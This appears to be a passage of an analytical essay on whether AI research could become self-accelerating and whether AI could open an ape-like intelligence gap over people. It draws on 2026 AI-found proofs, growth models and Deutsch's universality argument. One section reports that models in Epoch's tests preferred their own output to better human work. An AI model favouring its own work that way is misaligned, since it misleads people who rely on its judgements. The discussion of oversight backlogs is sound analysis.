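### How each side can answer the other

TasteVal partly addresses the problem of experiments. An AI that needs 2.3 times less experimental compute than an expert would reduce the time spent waiting for experiments as well as the time spent thinking, which would raise the limit in the example from 2.5 to about 5.8. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that a fully automated laboratory could sustain an acceleration across most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, the laboratory could do so only in the upper half of one key range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

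A sceptic can reply that the tasks ran on one chip and gave quick, reliable feedback, while some problems appear only in very large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do so better, but they say only more data can settle the question.

The estimates of r already account for diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find, so a value above 1 means that growth in AI labour more than makes up for them. But these estimates come from years when compute was also growing fast, and some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from compute. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make r look too high, but add that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make it look too low.

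Naam's factor of five to ten is harder to accept. His chart of the loop's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own calibration gives 9% against a required 15%, a shortfall of only about 1.7 times. Naam relies more on OpenAI's data from real work, which may be the better guide to the present. But the loop's present strength does not show how strong it will be when people do far less of the research. Naam is probably right that AI research is not running away now, and Chan and colleagues agree. They disagree about how much would change with further automation, and neither side has data from a laboratory close to full automation.

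### How long an explosion would take

Earlier estimates were already in years rather than days. *the ai explosion might never happen* reports that Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the warning, estimated a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

In the simple model, the time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast depends on r and on how long the first doubling takes. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on an estimate of how fast software is reducing the compute needed for training. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling of efficiency every nine months. Tadepalli's central rate also implies a doubling every nine months.

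| r | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 15 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| 1.4 | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

A loop can therefore be self-sustaining and still take more than a decade to become explosive. At r = 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, progress would take about 51 doublings to become ten times as fast, and would very likely reach some limit first. Chan and colleagues get 1.5 years with an r of about 1.4, rather than the 1.9 in the table, because their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because they also expect researchers to duplicate one another's work.

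Forecasts that give a large role to research taste predict faster progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes, among other things, that the ability to choose good problems improves as fast as the skills they measured.

Long training runs could slow all of these schedules. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new model takes three months, and successive models multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability rises 1,024-fold in a year. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability never becomes infinite.

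If each three-month training run brought only one doubling, progress that began with a doubling every 4.5 months could speed up by at most a factor of 1.5. Companies might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress this can bring.

Ord also notes that models of this kind mostly describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. They show how many more AI researchers the same chips could run, but not how much cleverer each would be.

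### Whether it would look like a jump

By Chan and colleagues' figures, software efficiency would be less than five months ahead of its old trend after a year of full automation. Claude Opus 4.6 was about seven months ahead of the trend on METR's measure, and few people considered that an explosion. After 17 months, the lead would be nearly two years. Under the formula, a ten-year discontinuity would come less than two months later, but only if software became about two billion times as efficient as at the start.

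People outside the company would see less of this, because they learn about models mainly when companies release them. If a company released its best model every six months, the gains in efficiency from one release to the next would be:

| Half-year after full automation | Gain on Chan and colleagues' figures | Gain at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Second | 4.9 times | 2.5 times |
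| Third | about 150 times | 2.5 times |

Researchers inside the company would see progress speed up every month, while the public would see two fairly ordinary releases and then an enormous leap, with little warning from the first release. If r were 1.07 and the first doubling took nine months, the gain per half-year would rise only from 1.58 times in the first to 1.63 times in the third, and nobody would notice a jump.

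## AI-found proofs and the size of a possible gap

Even if AI research ran away in this way, people might end up only a little behind the machines. The comparison with apes suggests a way to test how far behind they could fall. A chimpanzee can't follow even a short human proof, however long it studies. If AI were equally far ahead of people, they would be just as unable to understand some of its discoveries. Mathematics is a good place to look for such discoveries, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it, and because AI systems solved a great many open problems in 2026.

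### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby inputs give different outputs. The conjecture was that inputs far apart must then give different outputs too, so that anyone who knew the output could work out the input.

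A rule that looks reversible close up may not be reversible overall. On a spiral staircase, neighbouring steps lie above different patches of floor, but steps a full turn apart lie above the same patch. According to the conjecture, this kind of overlap can't happen with rules built from addition and multiplication.

On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a rule for three numbers that does. He had used the company's model Claude Fable to find it. If the inputs are x, y and z, and u stands for 1 + xy, the outputs are

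A = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 at every point, yet three different inputs give the same output:

| x | y | z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who remembers school algebra can check these rows in a few minutes. In the second row, xy is −3/2 and u is −1/2, so A is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. Checking the determinant takes longer but needs only routine calculus. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

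Finding the rule was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed it on his blog the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a rule this complicated could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, but three formulas of this size have only 360 adjustable coefficients. Tao therefore thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a rule.

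By then there was also a geometric explanation, which Tao set out in simpler terms. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, L₁, L₂ and L₃, so the same cubic comes from L₁ × L₂L₃, from L₂ × L₁L₃ and from L₃ × L₁L₂. These are the three inputs with one output. A small change to the factors can't turn one of these products into another, so nearby inputs still give different outputs.

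A linear and a quadratic expression together have five coefficients, and imposing two conditions leaves three free numbers. With the right conditions, the remaining possibilities match ordinary three-dimensional space exactly, and the result is essentially Alpöge's rule. Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that match. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a different approach and could explain which terms appear in the formulas, but not why the terms have the coefficients they do.

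The AI had helped to find something that people had missed for decades, but they understood most of it within a day. That is a large difference in the ability to discover things, with hardly any in the ability to understand them.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

A proof may need a long argument even when a counterexample can be short. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed their conjecture in 2009 to find out whether quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced on 6 November that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had found a proof.

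Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long list of random bits, and looks at the list T times. Its chance of answering yes is a polynomial in those bits, of degree at most 2T. A bit's influence measures how much the polynomial tends to change when that bit flips. According to the conjecture, any polynomial of degree d whose values stay between 0 and 1, and vary by more than a fixed amount, has at least one bit with an influence of at least 1 divided by some power of d.

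If that is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one:

1. It finds the bit with the most influence and reads it.
2. It puts the value into the polynomial, which now depends on fewer bits.
3. It repeats this until no influential bit remains. The polynomial is then almost constant, and its value gives the answer.

Each reading uses up some of a limited total influence, so the number of readings grows only as a power of T. The method works for most lists but not all. The new proof guarantees an influence of about 1/d⁶. For ten quantum looks, d is at most 20, so the guarantee is about one in 64 million, ignoring constant factors. This is weak, but it shrinks far more slowly than an exponential would, falling by a factor of 64 each time the number of looks doubles.

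Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reports that he had not yet understood the proof two days after the announcement, but that other experts had, and that four researchers had already written an exposition. Some of them may have had longer than two days, since PSI had told Aaronson of the result several weeks earlier. He also thought that people would very likely have found a proof themselves given some more years, so the AI's lead was again in speed.

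### Proofs that people have not yet understood

These two results are among the easiest to follow. Many others from the second half of 2026 are much longer or stranger:

| Month | Problem | What the AI system helped to prove |
|---|---|---|
| September | Navier–Stokes | With an outside force, the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time |
| October | Unique Games | Many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately |
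| October | L = BPL | Random choices don't help programs that use very little memory |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Prime numbers are spread about as evenly as chance would allow |
| November | VP ≠ VNP | A quantity called the permanent is much harder to calculate than the similar determinant |
| November | Matrix multiplication | The number of steps for two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25 |

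On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours of computing on each success. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most could not be checked as quickly as the Jacobian counterexample.

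The day after the release, it appeared to Aaronson that people had understood almost none of the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games conjecture. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. It cited irrelevant work and scattered related claims over many pages. It also used a recursive construction unlike the codes researchers usually try, which she called "some alien craziness". But she thought there might be a proof with a more natural code.

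Part of the difficulty was therefore bad writing, which better models or human editors could fix. Unfamiliar ideas are a better sign of a real gap, but not every proof contained them. Leech and colleagues note that one of the October papers, a 199-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to n can stray from the number expected if each integer x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the limit is √n, or about one million when n is a trillion. October's weaker result allowed n^(7/8), or about 32 billion. Alpöge had worked with Claude for about six weeks and released the proof as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.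 Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that several independent programs confirmed the proof the next day, and that Alpöge does not yet understand all of its arguments.

*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge bets most of it isn't needed. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects that mathematicians could cut it to fewer than 10,000 pages and perhaps fewer than 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. At ten pages per working day, one reader would need about 24 years to read 60,000 pages and about five months to read 1,000.

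A person may also have proved the hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a proof without AI, and a draft of about 900 pages became public within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that mathematicians are still working through the draft. If it is correct, this theorem can't be evidence of a gap like the one between humans and great apes.

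Aaronson expects people to take years to understand the AI proof because, as he writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". Five days later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he discussed the matrix multiplication result, whose most surprising part was a proof that no method can do better than n^2.25. He had never expected that kind of proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

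Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the proofs give slightly different lower bounds on the number of operations.

### Authors who cannot explain their own papers

Mathematicians have begun to change their rules because of such proofs. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI now makes it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The organisers worry that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own work.

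For STOC 2027, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors may use AI but should disclose how. An author must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the talk to reflect the authors' own understanding, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

These rules make sense only if people can still understand an AI-found proof when they try. The organisers are dealing with authors who haven't learned what is in their papers, which is a different problem from proofs that nobody could understand.

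People have so far understood the AI-found proofs that they have finished studying, but this is weaker evidence against an intelligence gap than it seems. Researchers finish the easy proofs first, so any proof beyond human understanding would still be among the unfinished ones, where it would look like a proof that only needs more time. People also posed the problems. Much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees lies in questions that a chimpanzee could never ask. If AI developed concepts that people couldn't grasp, its work on problems posed by people might not reveal them.

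### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do four years of human thinking in three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

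An ape-sized gap requires a difference in the quality of thinking, not just in speed or in the number of minds. A chimpanzee that thought 10,000 times as fast would make the same mistakes sooner, and a million cooperating chimpanzees would presumably still not prove a theorem. A person can understand what a fast mind or a large group has found, as long as a human could take each step.

The results of 2026 are much better evidence of speed and numbers than of quality. At three hours each, one model running continuously could have produced all 372 October results in about 47 days. If an expert needs three months to understand each result, one expert would need 93 years to understand them all, and a hundred experts would need nearly a year. If a similar batch arrived every month, the hundred experts would fall further behind, even if they could understand every proof.

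In practice, such a backlog could matter almost as much as a difference in quality, because someone who has to approve a plan by tomorrow gains little from being able to understand it in ten years. Bostrom also argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so a lead in speed might later bring other advantages.

### The range above human level

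*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sets out a scale that runs from AGI, at about human level, through artificial superintelligence (ASI) to a theoretical limit called Universal AI. It informally describes ASI as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of people. This is a higher standard than outperforming one person, but a system could meet it through speed and numbers, without producing any idea that a person couldn't follow.

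The theoretical limit builds on earlier work by two of the co-authors, Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg. In 2007 they defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected success in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Universal AI is the agent with the highest possible total.

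The definition establishes a maximum score, but not how far above people a real machine could score. No computer can run Universal AI exactly, because calculating K and trying every possible environment would take unlimited computation. An agent could also raise its score by making fewer mistakes, so a higher score doesn't have to mean that it has thoughts people can't understand.

Genewein and colleagues consider four routes from AGI to ASI: making AGI systems larger, finding a new kind of AI, combining many agents, and having AI improve itself. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to replace each AI system running today with more copies than there are people on Earth.

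That would certainly be a gain in numbers, but any gain in quality would depend on how ability responds to compute. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute, a decade would bring only ten such steps. Genewein and colleagues think progress could be anywhere between this steady pace and exponential growth, or faster still if AI speeds up its own development. They add that even ASI would not be omnipotent, and they expect a series of large changes to society rather than one.

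### The argument that human understanding is already universal

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a gap like the one between humans and apes can't occur again. He starts from a result in computer science, that a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. People can follow any program's instructions with pencil and paper, so they are universal in the same sense. If explaining something is a kind of computation, no explanation can be beyond people in principle. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but people can make up the difference with machines.

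Deutsch regards universality as something a system either has or lacks. In his view, people have it and apes don't, so there is no higher level for AI to reach. Language plays a similar role in an argument in the magazine *Philosophy Now*, as the last step of this kind. According to that argument, a species that can combine words without limit can express any thought that anyone can put into words, and a cleverer species could only do this better.

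The 2026 proofs fit this view quite well. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from a small set of logical rules, and a patient person could check any one of those steps, even in the 17.4 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

But a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding the whole. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it produces, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion. A person doing one operation a second, day and night, would take about 11,000 years to produce one token, and would still not know why the model had chosen it. Universality is also a low standard, since the chip in a washing machine would meet it if given enough memory, and that chip understands nothing. Deutsch can answer that people have the right program and the chip does not, but the result about universal computers does not establish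 that the human program is enough to understand every explanation.

Working memory is a further limit, since people can hold only about four separate items in mind. Paper stores more, but a reader still has to see how the items fit together. People might be unable to understand an idea that requires grasping 20 interacting parts at once, just as the learner with too little memory in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model could not learn repeating patterns.

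People work around their limited memory by combining many parts into one. The cancellation of about 1,300 terms in the Jacobian example looked like a miracle until mathematicians saw it as the multiplication of two simple expressions. If every important proof could be compressed like this, limited memory would delay understanding but not prevent it.

Some proofs, however, can't be made short. No formula can give, for every provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. With such a formula, a computer could find out whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to the limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements. Some short provable statements must therefore have no proof that a person could read in a lifetime. A machine might find and use proofs of a million or a billion pages, but nobody knows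 how many important theorems require them.

Deutsch's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that any truth is closed to people given unlimited time and memory, but a poor reason to expect them to keep up with a machine in practice. An AI might be able to teach people much of what it finds, as Moshkovitz's use of AI to read the Unique Games paper suggests. The blogger Alberto, in *Audience at a Magic Show*, is less hopeful and points to chess and Go, where the best players learned from the programs but did not catch up. Unlike a chess program's move, though, a proof contains its own justification, which helps the reader.

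### Why a single scale can mislead

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes AI as a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. On this view, neither a brilliant result nor a silly mistake is enough to judge an AI's general ability. The idea of an intelligence gap, by contrast, depends on ranking minds on a single scale, with apes below people and AI somewhere above.

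Any total score has this problem, including Legg and Hutter's. If two environments count equally, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other gets the same total as an agent that succeeds half the time in both. The Epoch Capabilities Index gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. But Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

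The differences between models are larger outside standard tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

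In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch is one small organisation with its own standards, so the exact scores may not carry over to other workplaces. Still, systems that solve famous problems in mathematics can't match an ordinary employee there. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted.

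Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky, however, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Epoch's results favour Understanding AI's reading for now, since a mind as far above people as people are above apes should not struggle with office research.

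One weakness of Bostrom's comparison with gorillas is that people build AI systems, choose what they learn and test them before release, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. People can also use one AI system to check another. These advantages affect who has power, but they do not make a system any less intelligent.

A very large gap is also possible if an AI's abilities are uneven. Humans came to dominate because of a few very important abilities, though apes are still better at some things. The chimpanzees in Herrmann's study beat the toddlers at reaching a reward with a stick, and wild chimpanzees climb far better than people. An AI could likewise pull far ahead in science or strategy while remaining poor at other work, especially if people or other programs made up for its weaknesses.

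Models may also overcome their current weaknesses quickly, as they did in 2026 with the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But their ability to judge which findings matter may improve more slowly, because it is harder to test and train than the ability to win a game with fixed rules.
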